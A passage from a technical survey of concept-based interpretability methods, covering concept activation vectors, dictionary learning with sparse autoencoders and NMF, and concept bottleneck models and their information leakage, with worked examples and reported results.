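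CAVs can also be *entangled*, meaning that the CAV for one concept also responds to another concept. Nicolson and colleagues deliberately caused this by training a network on images in which triangles were the only red shapes. The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" became more similar, and "red" got a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", whose definition doesn't mention colour. Because the network had recognised every striped triangle in the test images, the researchers judged that it probably didn't use red and that the score was misleading.

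The network finds every striped triangle, so it doesn't need red, but red could still add to its score for triangles. In these images, red would have been good evidence of a triangle. The TCAV score alone doesn't show whether the network uses red or the CAV for red merely encodes triangles as well. Nicolson and colleagues suggest comparing the CAVs of related concepts by cosine similarity, to check whether concepts that should be independent or opposed really are.

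A CAV's meaning can also include position. When h covers every grid position, we can split v by position and measure the length of each part to map where in the image the CAV responds. CAVs trained on images with stripes only on the left had nearly all their length on the left. Nicolson and colleagues used such CAVs to study a class defined as striped triangles on the left. "Stripes on the left" had a high TCAV score, while "stripes on the right" often didn't differ significantly from random concepts. In this case, the spatial CAVs correctly showed that the network treated the same texture differently depending on its position.

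They tried all three checks on a network trained to recognise melanoma, with concepts taken from a clinical dataset of skin lesions. CAVs trained against random images detected the medical concepts with only 50–65% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Replacing the random images with images of lesions labelled as lacking the concept raised the accuracy to 60–75%. Many TCAV scores were consistent across layers, and irregular features of a lesion counted towards malignancy, as a doctor would expect.

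Nicolson and colleagues nevertheless decided that neither set of CAVs could support an explanation. In the more accurate set, concepts with opposite meanings often had the most similar CAVs. For example, the CAV for regular vascular structures had a cosine similarity of 0.11 with the CAV for irregular ones, and zero or less with every other. The researchers suspect that sharing the same counterexamples made the pair similar, which would make sense because any vascular structure, regular or not, distinguishes a lesion from one that has none. A similarity of 0.11 is small, so it doesn't prove that the CAVs are wrong, but plausible TCAV scores are weak evidence when the concept classifiers are this inaccurate.

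### Reading only the strongest activations

A transformer has a latent vector for every token or image patch, so one input has many activations for the same concept. Most of these activations are noisy. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a photograph of a dog reflected in a car mirror, in which the activations for "person" are fairly high where the dog is.

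Goldberg and colleagues compared activations on tokens that humans had labelled as belonging to a concept with activations on tokens from inputs without the concept. They set a threshold that only 2% of the tokens from concept-free inputs exceeded. Even in the best layer, on average only about 40% of the concept tokens exceeded this threshold.

To decide whether a concept occurs anywhere in an input, they use only the concept's highest activation on any token. They compared this rule with several alternatives on three image datasets and three text datasets, using concept directions from linear classifiers in the model Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct. For every method based on concept directions, they chose the layer and threshold that worked best on separate validation data. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases found.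 A perfect score is 1.

| Dataset | Average over tokens | Summary token | Asking the model | Highest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (images) | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| OpenSurfaces (images) | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Pascal (images) | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| PERSUADE (text) | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| El Capitan (text) | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| GoEmotions (text) | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

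For most concepts, detection was best when only the top 5–10% of activations on the concept's own tokens exceeded the threshold.

This result follows partly from the rule, which a single token can trigger. If each concept-free token has a 2% chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others, an image with 200 such tokens has a 98% chance of at least one false alarm. Such a rule needs a high threshold whatever the network does. The result therefore shows that a single middling activation is poor evidence of the concept, but not that weaker activations carry no information.

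Goldberg and colleagues also offer an explanation for why the strongest activations stand out. Suppose an attention head selects tokens by their activation for a concept and writes its output along that concept's direction. A token with a high activation then attends more to other tokens with high activations and receives a larger increase from them. Gaps between activations grow from layer to layer, and when most tokens have low activations and a few have high ones, the gaps at the top grow fastest. With enough layers, the highest activations would become nearly equal in relative terms, but Goldberg and colleagues argue that real networks have too few. They found such heads for every concept and model they studied, and disabling these heads shrank the gaps more than disabling random ones did. The theory doesn't explain why a few activations are higher to begin with.

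A high threshold improved detection except for concepts from sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that learn to rewrite h with only a few active coordinates. For these concepts, detection was about equally good at every threshold Goldberg and colleagues tried. They think this is because training the autoencoders already encourages sparse activations.

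## Deriving concept activations without labels

Labelled examples can only reveal concepts that someone thought to look for. To find others, an analyst can search the latent activations for directions that help describe many inputs, then work out what each direction means. This search is generally called dictionary learning.

### One equation, many solutions

Run n inputs through the network and stack their latent vectors as the rows of a matrix A, which has n rows and d columns. Dictionary learning looks for two matrices whose product is close to A:

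A ≈ ZD

As before, the K rows of the dictionary D are concept directions. Each row of Z lists the K concept activations for one input. The fitting objective is to minimise the total squared residual, ‖A − ZD‖².

Many dictionaries fit A equally well, because ZM and M⁻¹D have the same product as Z and D for any invertible K × K matrix M. Every method therefore needs a constraint. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) shows that several methods that look dissimilar solve this problem under different constraints.

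| Method | Constraint | What it assumes about concepts |
|---|---|---|
| k-means clustering | Each row of Z has a single 1 and is otherwise 0 | Each input shows one concept, and inputs that share it lie close together |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | The directions have length 1 and are at right angles | Concepts lie along perpendicular directions in which the data vary a lot |
| Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) | Z and D have no negative entries | Concepts only add activity and never cancel it |
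| Archetypal dictionary | Each direction is a weighted average of latent vectors, and Z has no negative entries | Some inputs show a concept nearly alone |
| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | A small network computes Z from A, and most entries are 0 | Each input contains only a few of a large number of concepts |

To see how much the constraint matters, suppose a layer with two units encodes concept 1 along d₁ = (1, 0) and concept 2 along d₂ = (1, 1). One image shows only concept 1, another shows only concept 2, and a third shows both, so their latent vectors are (1, 0), (1, 1), and (2, 1). Ideally, a method would return d₁ and d₂.

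- With two clusters, k-means has to put the third image in the same cluster as one of the others. A third cluster could hold the combination, but ten concepts have over a thousand combinations.
- PCA can't return both d₁ and d₂, because they are only 45 degrees apart. After subtracting the mean of the three vectors, it returns the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), rescaled to length 1.
- NMF can return d₁ and d₂. But it can equally well return (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are just the units, or pair (1, 0) with any direction between (1, 1) and (0, 1).
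- An archetypal dictionary with two directions has to contain exactly d₁ and d₂ to reconstruct all three vectors. If no image showed concept 2 alone, however, it would contain (1, 0) and (2, 1), and the combination would pass for a concept.

The sparse autoencoder's answer depends on how strongly its training favours zeros, as a later example shows.

### Clusters and parts

In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) introduced ACE, which uses k-means to find concepts in image classifiers. They took 50 images of one class and cut each into segments at three resolutions, with 15, 50 or 80 segments per image. They resized every segment to the network's input size, ran it through the network and clustered the resulting latent vectors. After removing segments far from their cluster's centre, they treated each cluster as a concept. Its segments replaced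 the examples a person would otherwise collect for TCAV, and the TCAV importance score was calculated in the same way.

Cutting the images into segments makes the one-concept constraint more reasonable, since a segment may well show only a wheel. But the network then receives isolated, stretched segments unlike its training images, and Fel, Boutin and colleagues warn that this could bias the explanation.

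The clusters look coherent to people. When Ghorbani and colleagues asked 30 people to pick the odd one out of six images, they were right 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% for human-labelled concepts. ACE can also find concepts that people might not think to test. For the class "basketball", the most important concept was the players' jerseys, not the ball. The researchers then found jerseys in 48 of 50 basketball training images they checked.

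Two later methods for images, ICE and CRAFT, use NMF, which lets one image contain several concepts in different amounts. The ICE paper compares several dimensionality reduction methods and favors NMF for both interpretability and fidelity to the model, but some overviews list ICE under PCA. ICE factorizes the latent vectors at each grid position, so its concept activations show where in the image a concept occurs. *CRAFT* (2022) averages the activations of each random image crop into one vector and factorizes these vectors. It can then repeat the factorization at an earlier layer, on images that contain a given concept, to break that concept into simpler ones.

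Fel, Boutin and colleagues compared the three classical constraints on the last layer before the output in several image classifiers. The table below gives the results for ResNet-50, averaged over ten classes. The error is relative to the size of the latent vectors, and the last column measures how much the directions changed across different subsets of the images.

| Method | Reconstruction error | Share of activations equal to 0 | Change between subsets |
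|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0 | 0.38 |
| NMF | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| k-means | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 |

PCA had the smallest error, because a theorem guarantees that no other set of K directions does better. NMF's error was only slightly larger, nearly half of its activations were zero, and its directions changed much less. When all the images come from one class, PCA can also miss a concept that every image shares, such as the head in photographs of dogs, because its directions follow the variation in the data.

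All three errors are large. When each class has at most a few dozen concepts, much of the latent vector stays in the residual. How much this changes the output depends on which directions the output weights are sensitive to.

### Concept activations for a new input

Fitting A ≈ ZD produces concept activations only for the inputs in A. To explain a new photograph, we keep D fixed and find the activations that best reconstruct its latent vector. *CRAFT* solves a non-negative least-squares problem:

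z = the non-negative vector that minimises ½‖h − zD‖²

For h = (3, 1) in the opening example, this gives the coefficients 2 and 1, while the inner products with the same directions are 3 and 4. The inner products are larger because the two directions overlap, so each inner product also includes a contribution from the other concept. For concept 2, the inner product of 4 is the sum of 2 from concept 2 itself (coefficient 1 times d₂·d₂ = 2) and 2 from concept 1 (coefficient 2 times d₁·d₂ = 1).

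In general, if ĥ = h, the vector of inner products is hDᵀ = zDDᵀ. When the directions are linearly independent, we can undo the overlap and recover the coefficients:

z = hDᵀ(DDᵀ)⁻¹

Coefficients and inner products agree for every h only if DDᵀ is the identity matrix, which is the constraint PCA imposes. Otherwise, the choice between them can change the explanation. For example, an image with h = (1, 0) contains only concept 1. Its coefficient for concept 2 is correctly 0, but its inner product with d₂ is 1.

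A drawback of coefficients is that they depend on the rest of the dictionary. If we delete d₂, the best approximation to (3, 1) is 3·d₁, so the activation of concept 1 rises from 2 to 3 even though the photograph and the network are the same. The inner product with d₁ is 3 with or without d₂.

### Sparse autoencoders

Solving an optimization problem for every input is slow when there are millions of inputs and thousands of concepts. A sparse autoencoder learns a shortcut. Its encoder computes the concept activations in one pass, and its decoder reconstructs h from them:

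z = σ(hE + b)

ĥ = zD + c

E is a matrix with d rows and K columns, b and c are vectors of constants, and σ is a nonlinear function that produces zeros and positive numbers. Training adjusts all of these weights to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + α·(z₁ + … + z_K)

averaged over many inputs. The second term penalises activity, so the SAE uses a feature only if it reduces the reconstruction error enough to pay for itself.

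Each feature has two vectors, a column of E that detects it and a row of D that adds it back. These correspond to the probe and representation vectors that Garg and colleagues distinguish. In the two-unit example, the probe vectors form an encoder that recovers the coefficients exactly, but the coefficients of larger dictionaries are harder to recover in a single pass. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) compares one step of an NMF solver to a linear layer followed by a ReLU, so a solver that takes many steps works like a deeper encoder.

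The standard choice for σ is ReLU, and the penalty then makes activations too small. Suppose h is exactly 2 units long in the direction of one concept, and that direction has length 1. The SAE pays (2 − z)² + αz, which for α = 0.4 is smallest at z = 1.8. Two common variants limit activity in σ instead. If a = hE + b, they compute

- TopK: z_k = a_k if a_k is among the m largest entries of a, and 0 otherwise
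- JumpReLU: z_k = a_k if a_k is above a threshold θ_k, and 0 otherwise

TopK allows the same number of active features on every input, whether the image shows a blank wall or a crowded street. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature, so the number of active features can vary.

SAEs train on small batches with the same software as other neural networks, which makes very large datasets practical. Fel, Lubana and colleagues trained SAEs on over 250 million latent vectors that DINOv2, a vision transformer, produced from ImageNet. With 2,000 concepts, about 90% of them zero on a typical input, a TopK SAE explained 89.5% of the variance in the latent activations, compared with 67.4% for a variant of NMF that allows negative directions.

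### Two exact explanations of one input

The formula for recovering coefficients fails when a dictionary has more directions than the layer has units, because DDᵀ then has no inverse. As the opening example showed, different mixtures that are equally sparse can reconstruct the same h. The method therefore needs another rule to choose between them, and that rule can change the explanation.

Suppose the third direction is now d₃ = (2, 1), so that h = (3, 1) also equals 1·d₁ + 1·d₃. A step along d₃ changes the score by 3, so the two explanations of the score of 5 are:

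| Explanation | Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Concept 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h = 2·d₁ + 1·d₂ | 4 | 1 | – |
| h = 1·d₁ + 1·d₃ | 2 | – | 3 |

Concept 1 accounts for 80% of the score in one explanation and 40% in the other. A TopK SAE with m = 2 could produce either. A penalty on total activation is lower for the explanation with d₃, even if we rescale all directions to length 1, as SAE training usually does (the totals are then about 3.24 with d₃ and 3.41 without). But the penalty is meant to make the activations sparse, and a lower penalty is no evidence that the network computes the score from concepts 1 and 3.

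### Features that absorb or split

The new direction d₃ is the sum of d₁ and d₂, and SAE training can favor learning such sums. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes a case in which one feature stands for words that start with the letter L and another for the word "lion". Both should be active on "lion", but the "lion" feature can prevent the L feature from activating, which is called feature absorption.

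The two-unit layer shows why this happens. Let d₁ stand for "starts with L" and d₂ for whatever else is distinctive about "lion". The word "lion" has both properties, so its latent vector is d₁ + d₂ = (2, 1). An SAE with separate features for d₁ and d₂ needs two active features to reconstruct this vector, while an SAE with a feature along (2, 1) needs only one. Training for sparsity therefore favours the feature along (2, 1), and the "starts with L" feature stays at zero on "lion".

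A feature that seems to detect words starting with L has exceptions that its label doesn't mention, which reduces concept correctness. Someone who looks only at the feature's strongest activations would miss these exceptions. The reconstruction is unaffected, and the network's own latent vector contains d₁ in full.

Feature splitting happens when an analyst trains a larger SAE and several specific features replace a general one. For example, features for different breeds might replace a feature for dogs. Each of these could be a good concept, but an explanation that uses them no longer has a single number for "dog". Paulo and Belrose report that a second SAE trained on the directions of the first can break its features into more specific ones, so there may be no natural size at which to stop. The analyst's choice of K therefore also determines how general the concepts will be.

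### Different runs, different dictionaries

The result of training an SAE depends on its random initial weights. Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs, with 32,768 features each, on one MLP block of the small language model Pythia 160M. Both saw the same data in the same order and differed only in the random seed. They paired features across the two SAEs to maximize the pairs' average similarity. They called a feature shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched it to the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

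Only 42% of the features were shared between runs. For an SAE with about 131,000 features on the much larger Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Adding runs only slowly raised the share of features found in more than one. With nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in each still had no match in the other eight.

Some of the features without a partner were interpretable. One activates on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activations well. Its closest match in the other run activated on small groups of characters inside longer words. The choice of seed can therefore leave a recognisable concept out of an explanation even when the concept is present in the latent activations.

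Paulo and Belrose found that training runs agreed more when training was longer and dictionaries were smaller, and that runs of ReLU SAEs with a penalty on total activation agreed more than runs of TopK SAEs. They found no evidence of absorption in their SAEs, but say the available test may not suit MLP blocks.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) asked which SAE features recur across training runs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and calculated how often each feature of one SAE had a close match in the others. The average was about 75%. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the SAEs had fewer features and matching depended only on the decoder vectors. Most features recurred either in nearly every run or in almost none.

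Removing some of the stable features, those that returned, damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable features. Unstable features were also more likely to respond to the surface form of the text. The word "substring" appeared in the automatically written descriptions of 38.9% of unstable features, compared with 11.3% of stable ones.

Gerasimov and colleagues think much of the instability arises because SAEs divide up the same region of latent space in different ways. For example, if two concepts vary together in a plane, one SAE might describe the plane with one pair of directions and another SAE with a different pair, so the features don't match even though both SAEs capture the plane. Consistent with this, the unstable directions from one run spanned a subspace that closely approximated those from other runs. However, these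 subspaces had an effective dimension of about 60% of d, so some overlap was inevitable.

If this account is right, different runs find the same region but different individual concepts, and an explanation shows the reader the individual concepts. One remedy is to repeat the training many times. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several SAEs, removed duplicates and started a new SAE from the features that recurred most often. After brief tuning, the new SAE reconstructed h nearly as well as an ordinary one.

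### Tying directions to the data

Archetypal SAEs instead restrict where the directions can lie. An ordinary SAE can place a direction anywhere, including parts of latent space that no input comes near. Fel, Lubana and colleagues require each direction to be a weighted average of real latent vectors:

D = WC, where each row of W is non-negative and sums to 1

Ideally, the rows of C would be all the latent vectors in the dataset, but there are far too many, so the researchers used 32,000 cluster centres from k-means. Averages of cluster centres can't reach the extremes of the data, so a relaxed version, RA-SAE, adds a small correction Λ, giving D = WC + Λ.

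To measure stability, they matched the directions from different runs one to one and averaged the cosine similarities. A score of 1 means identical dictionaries. The results on DINOv2 were:

| Method | Variance explained | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 83.9% | 0.710 |
| TopK SAE | 89.5% | 0.542 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 89.9% | 0.539 |
| NMF with directions inside the data | 55.5% | 0.933 |
| RA-SAE | 89.3% | 0.927 |

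RA-SAE is therefore almost as stable as NMF and reconstructs h about as well as the best SAEs. Some of this stability may come from how training begins. In Fel, Lubana and colleagues' pseudocode, W starts as an identity matrix, which places each direction at one cluster centre. Runs with the same centres then start from the same dictionary, whatever the seed.

Stable directions can also be wrong, since a method that always returned the individual units would get a perfect stability score. Fel, Lubana and colleagues so ran two further tests. In one, they checked whether the dictionary contained directions close to the classifier's own output weights for each class. For a ConvNeXt network and 32,000 concepts, the average alignment was 0.56 for the most relaxed RA-SAE and 0.17 for TopK. With only 512 concepts, the same RA-SAE scored 0.12, worse than TopK.

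For the other test, they made collages of four objects and, for each kind of object, looked for a concept activation that showed whether it was present. On DINOv2, RA-SAE's accuracy was 94% and TopK's was 81%. Each collection had between 9 and 20 kinds of object, so if all were equally common, always answering "absent" would be right 56–80% of the time. TopK's accuracy is therefore less impressive than it looks, and RA-SAE's lead over it is more impressive.

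### Adding agreement with the output

The methods so far use only the latent activations and ignore what the network does with them. A residual can be small and still change the output if it lies in a direction to which the output is sensitive. Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, add a second term to NMF that penalises such changes:

½‖A − ZD‖² + λ·KL(f(A) ‖ f(ZD))

Here f includes the final step that turns class scores into probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the original and reconstructed activations lead to the same probabilities, and grows as the probabilities become more different. The constant λ sets the weight of the divergence relative to the reconstruction error.

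FACE was compared with ICE and CRAFT on photographs that the network had classified correctly, using 25 concepts per class. For a ResNet-34, the mean squared errors and KL divergences were:

| Dataset | ICE: error | ICE: KL | CRAFT: error | CRAFT: KL | FACE: error | FACE: KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.296 | 0.359 | 0.451 | 0.240 | 0.497 | 0.220 |
| COCO | 0.308 | 0.596 | 0.457 | 0.600 | 0.462 | 0.458 |
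| CelebA | 0.148 | 0.212 | 0.498 | 0.110 | 0.375 | 0.021 |

ICE reconstructed the latent activations best on every dataset, but on ImageNet and CelebA its reconstructions changed the probabilities most. This is good evidence that reconstruction error is a poor guide to how much a reconstruction changes the output. In one extreme case, the COCO class "train", the network still chose the right class for 100% of FACE's reconstructions but only 40% of CRAFT's.

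FACE's low KL divergence is less surprising, because FACE minimises it directly. A low divergence also does not guarantee close agreement. By a standard inequality, if the divergence is ε, the total difference between two sets of probabilities is at most √(2ε). For the ImageNet value of 0.220, this limit is 0.66, compared with a largest possible difference of 2.

A drawback of FACE is that its concept activations depend partly on the output they are supposed to explain, because it adjusts Z and D together. A concept may receive a higher activation because this brings the prediction closer, even if it makes the reconstruction of h worse. Bhusal and colleagues list as a limitation that they didn't test whether people find the resulting concepts easier or harder to understand.

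### Starting from names

All these methods leave someone to name the concepts afterwards. In July 2026, Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, proposed a method that reverses the order. Language-Anchored Decomposition (LAD) fixes the concept activations first and then learns the directions:

1. A language model proposes 25 short visual descriptions for a class, such as "pointy ears" for cats.
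2. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, scores how well each description fits each position in each training image. To direct CLIP to a position, the method draws a small red circle there.
3. These scores become the matrix Z. With Z fixed, LAD finds the non-negative D that best reconstructs the network's latent vectors at the same positions.
4. For a new image, LAD keeps D and computes the concept activations by non-negative least squares, as CRAFT does.

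The third step resembles learning from labelled examples, with CLIP supplying the labels. But a CAV comes from predicting the label from h, while LAD predicts h from the labels, so it looks for the direction that encodes the concept. In the earlier example with shared noise, LAD would give (1, 0).

Akash and colleagues tested LAD on 500 ImageNet classes with a ResNet-34. The network chose the same class from LAD's reconstructions as from the original activations 100.0% of the time. The figures for FACE, ICE and CRAFT were all above 97%, so failures like CRAFT's on trains seem to be exceptions. Removing LAD's highest-ranked concepts hurt the predictions slightly less than removing FACE's (scores of 0.902 and 0.939), although LAD did better on photographs of the retina.

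When the researchers let Z vary freely, as in ordinary NMF, the removal score fell from 0.902 to 0.507. They conclude that the language scores steer LAD towards directions the classifier uses. That may be true, but a method doesn't need names to score highly, since CRAFT reached 0.808 and FACE 0.939 without them.

These tests check the directions but not whether their names are accurate. If CLIP gives high scores to "pointy ears" and "whiskers" at the same positions, the fit can't separate the changes in h that belong to each, so the direction for one may include part of the other. CLIP isn't used in the last step, so a new image gets a high activation for "pointy ears" whenever its latent vector contains enough of the learned direction, even if the image shows no ears.

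## Building concept activations into the model

The methods described so far take a finished network and compute concept activations alongside it. The network still computes its output from h, whatever those activations are. An alternative is to build a model whose output depends on the concept activations alone. Such a concept bottleneck model (CBM) has three stages:

h = g(x), then z = P(h), then y = q(z)

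The last function, q, is usually simple and takes only z as input. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived this older idea with a method that works for most modern networks. The method resizes one layer to have one unit per concept, then trains each unit to match human labels for its concept. Its main drawback is that the training data need concept labels as well as output labels.

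Koh and colleagues tried the method on two tasks. One model graded the severity of arthritis in 36,369 knee x-rays, using ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs and a narrow joint space. The other identified 200 bird species in CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs, using 112 attributes such as wing colour.

### Three ways to train a bottleneck

Training has to make the concept activations match the concept labels and the output match the output labels. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of combining these aims:

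- Independent training fits q to the true concept values. It therefore meets predicted concept values for the first time when someone uses the model.
- Sequential training fits the concept predictor first, then fits q to its predictions.
- Joint training adjusts the whole model at once to minimise (output loss) + λ·(concept loss), so the output labels can influence what the concept activations become.

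With a very small λ, joint training produces an ordinary network that ignores the concepts. The results were:

| Training | Error in knee grade | Error in bird species | Error in knee concepts | Error in bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 0.529 | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 0.527 | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 0.543 | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 0.680 | 9.3% |

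The knee errors are root mean square errors for grades from 0 to 3. For the ordinary network, the concept errors come from linear probes trained afterwards.

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the x-rays, probably because radiologists use these same concepts to assign the grade. It reduced accuracy somewhat on the birds, though joint training recovered most of the loss. In both tasks, the bottleneck models predicted the concepts much better than probes on an ordinary network did.

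A network could achieve a low concept error on the birds by recognising the species and inferring all 112 attributes from it, without detecting each one in the image. This is possible because Koh and colleagues cleaned up the noisy attribute labels by majority vote within each species, so if most crows in the data had black wings, every crow got the label "black wings".

### Correcting a concept

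A user who disagrees with a concept activation can change it and run q again. Suppose the model computes the severity of arthritis as 0.5 + 1.5·(bone spur) + 1.0·(narrow joint), and the activations for an x-ray are 0.9 and 0.2, so the predicted severity is 2.05. If a radiologist sees that the supposed spur is an image artefact and sets its activation to 0, the prediction drops to 0.7.

Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted concept values with the true ones from the dataset. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Without corrections, the independently trained model was slightly worse than the others. It did best when they corrected all ten concepts, which makes sense because its q had learned from true concept values. In a joint model with λ = 0.01, corrections slightly increased the error.

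For the birds, the sequential and joint models connected q to unbounded scores instead of probabilities, so no value obviously meant "present". The researchers used a score near the top or bottom of the range seen in training. Connecting q to probabilities made corrections work better but raised the joint model's error from 19.9% to 22.4%.

A correction changes the model's description of the patient, and the new output doesn't predict what treatment would do. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may be good evidence of arthritis without causing it. Correcting a wrong value for swelling can make the predicted grade more accurate, but reducing the swelling wouldn't cure the arthritis.

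### What the bottleneck guarantees

If the explanation consists of z and the function q, the surrogate that predicts the output from the explanation is q itself. The predicted output then equals the model's output on every input, so the last step is faithful by construction. If q is also linear, each concept contributes its weight times its activation, and the contributions add up to the score. (Koh and colleagues used a linear q for the birds but a small three-layer network for the knees, which is harder to read.)

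None of this makes the activations correct. The model computes z with a deep network as opaque as any other, and q would be just as faithful to an activation named "bone spur" that responded to the brand of x-ray machine. Koh and colleagues tested one such risk by pasting birds onto new backgrounds, giving each species its own kind of background in training and shuffling the backgrounds in testing. The joint model misidentified 48.2% of the birds and the ordinary network 62.7%. The bottleneck helped because many species share each concept, which weakens the concept's link with any one background. But the joint model got 6.9% of the concepts wrong, compared with 3.1% on the original photographs, which suggests that its concept activations partly tracked the background.

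### Leakage

Even a concept activation that is always on the right side of 0.5 can carry information beyond the concept it is named for. Suppose a joint model has to tell crows from ravens, and its only concept is "black wings". Every bird in the data has black wings, so the concept is useless for this task. But training can produce an activation of 0.95 for crows and 0.75 for ravens. Both round to 1, so concept accuracy is perfect, yet q can separate every crow from every raven by checking whether the activation is above 0.85. The explanation for a raven would be "black wings: 0.75", which is faithful to the model but doesn't show how the model uses the number. If a user corrected the value to 1, the model would classify the raven as a crow.

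*Leakage* occurs when a concept activation encodes information beyond its concept. It can happen because the concept loss rewards the activation for predicting the concept but doesn't stop it from encoding other things.

Researchers noticed the problem within a year of Koh and colleagues' paper. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu and colleagues trained models with a single concept and compared them with an oracle that predicted the output from that concept's true value. The joint model had a much lower error than the oracle, which would be impossible if the joint model's concept activation carried only information about the concept. Independent and sequential models did about as well as the oracle.

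However, sequential training doesn't rule out leakage. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes an experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues in which a sequential model classified handwritten digits as odd or even using only two concepts, "is a 3" and "is a 4". With the true values of these concepts and ten equally common digits, the best possible accuracy is 60%, because the model can only guess for the other eight digits. With predicted probabilities, accuracy was much higher. A concept predictor trained without output labels may still give an 8 a slightly higher probability of being a 3 than it gives a 1, and q can learn from such differences.

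Rounding each activation to 0 or 1 before passing it to q would stop the leak in the crow example, though the model could then only guess the species. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) calls the rounded values hard concepts and the unrounded ones soft. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes rounding as an ad hoc way to impose a bottleneck. Independent training also prevents q from learning to use extra information, but *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) notes that it tends to perform worse, because q is not trained on the imperfect predictions it later receives.

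Researchers at first measured leakage indirectly, for example by checking how accurately a model still predicts the label when it receives only concepts that are irrelevant to the task. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), Parisini and colleagues instead use mutual information, I(A; B), which is the amount by which learning A reduces uncertainty about B. Their concepts-task leakage score is based on the difference

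I(predicted concept; output label) − I(true concept; output label)

In the example with equal numbers of crows and ravens, the true value of "black wings" provides no information about the species and the activation provides one bit, so one bit has leaked. A negative difference means the model has learned the concept badly. A second score, interconcept leakage, compares how much information two predicted concepts provide about each other with how much their true values provide.

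*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) extends the older test with irrelevant concepts to the whole bottleneck. It ranks the concepts from least to most correlated with the label, then trains one classifier on the true values of the first few concepts and another on their predicted values. If the second classifier does better, the concepts leak.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) calculated both of Parisini and colleagues' scores for four kinds of bottleneck model, using one training run of each:

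| Model | Concepts-task leakage | Interconcept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic CBM | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based CBM | 0.002 | 0.000 |

A concept embedding model represents each concept by a vector instead of a single number, which leaves more room for other information. The energy-based model has the lowest leakage scores of the four because it predicts the label from the image, not from its concepts. Since the output doesn't depend on the concepts, they don't need to carry extra information. Low leakage is therefore a good sign only if we also know that the model computes its output from the concepts.

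Some researchers think leakage is worth having. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out that restricting q to the bottleneck can substantially reduce accuracy. This is clearly true when the list of concepts is incomplete, as in the crow example, where the model can tell the species apart only through leakage. But someone who reads "black wings: 0.75" cannot know that it means "raven", so leakage improves accuracy but makes the explanation worse.

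### Bottlenecks for a finished network

Few datasets have concept labels, and retraining a large network takes a lot of compute. A *post-hoc* CBM therefore freezes an existing network and trains only the concept projection P and the classifier q. Concept labels commonly come from two sources.

Concept labels can come from a separate dataset whose images are already labeled, such as Broden, which Bau and colleagues assembled to label units, or from a model that matches images with text. A *label-free* CBM takes a list of concepts from a language model, uses CLIP to score how well each concept's name fits each training image, and trains P to reproduce these scores. The variant VLG-CBM marks a concept as present if an object detector, Grounding DINO, finds it in the image.

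A post-hoc CBM is a new model. Its q is faithful to its own output, but the original network may have reached the same answer in a different way.

Some post-hoc CBMs regain lost accuracy by adding a residual path r, so that the output becomes

y = q(z) + r(h)

In the two-unit example with a score of 5, a bottleneck with only concept 1 accounts for 4 points, and a residual path could supply the missing point directly from h. But h also contains concept 1, so the formula allows r to supply all 5 points. A user who then set concept 1 to zero would see no change in the score. Koh and colleagues foresaw this problem with any side channel around the bottleneck, because the channel may implicitly use the concept that the user is trying to correct. If a model has such a path, a list of concept contributions is incomplete without the contribution of r.

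### Random concepts that predict well

Developers usually judge a post-hoc CBM by its accuracy on the task. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that this tells us almost nothing about the concepts. They call a concept projection faithful if it minimises the expected error

E[L(P(h), c)]

where c stands for the true concept values, L measures the mismatch, and the average runs over the inputs of the actual task. This is a definition of concept correctness, since it compares z with the world and doesn't mention the network's output. It also asks only for the best result that h allows. If the network had discarded all information about wing colour, the faithful projection would give every bird the same activation for "black wings", equal to the share of birds that have them.

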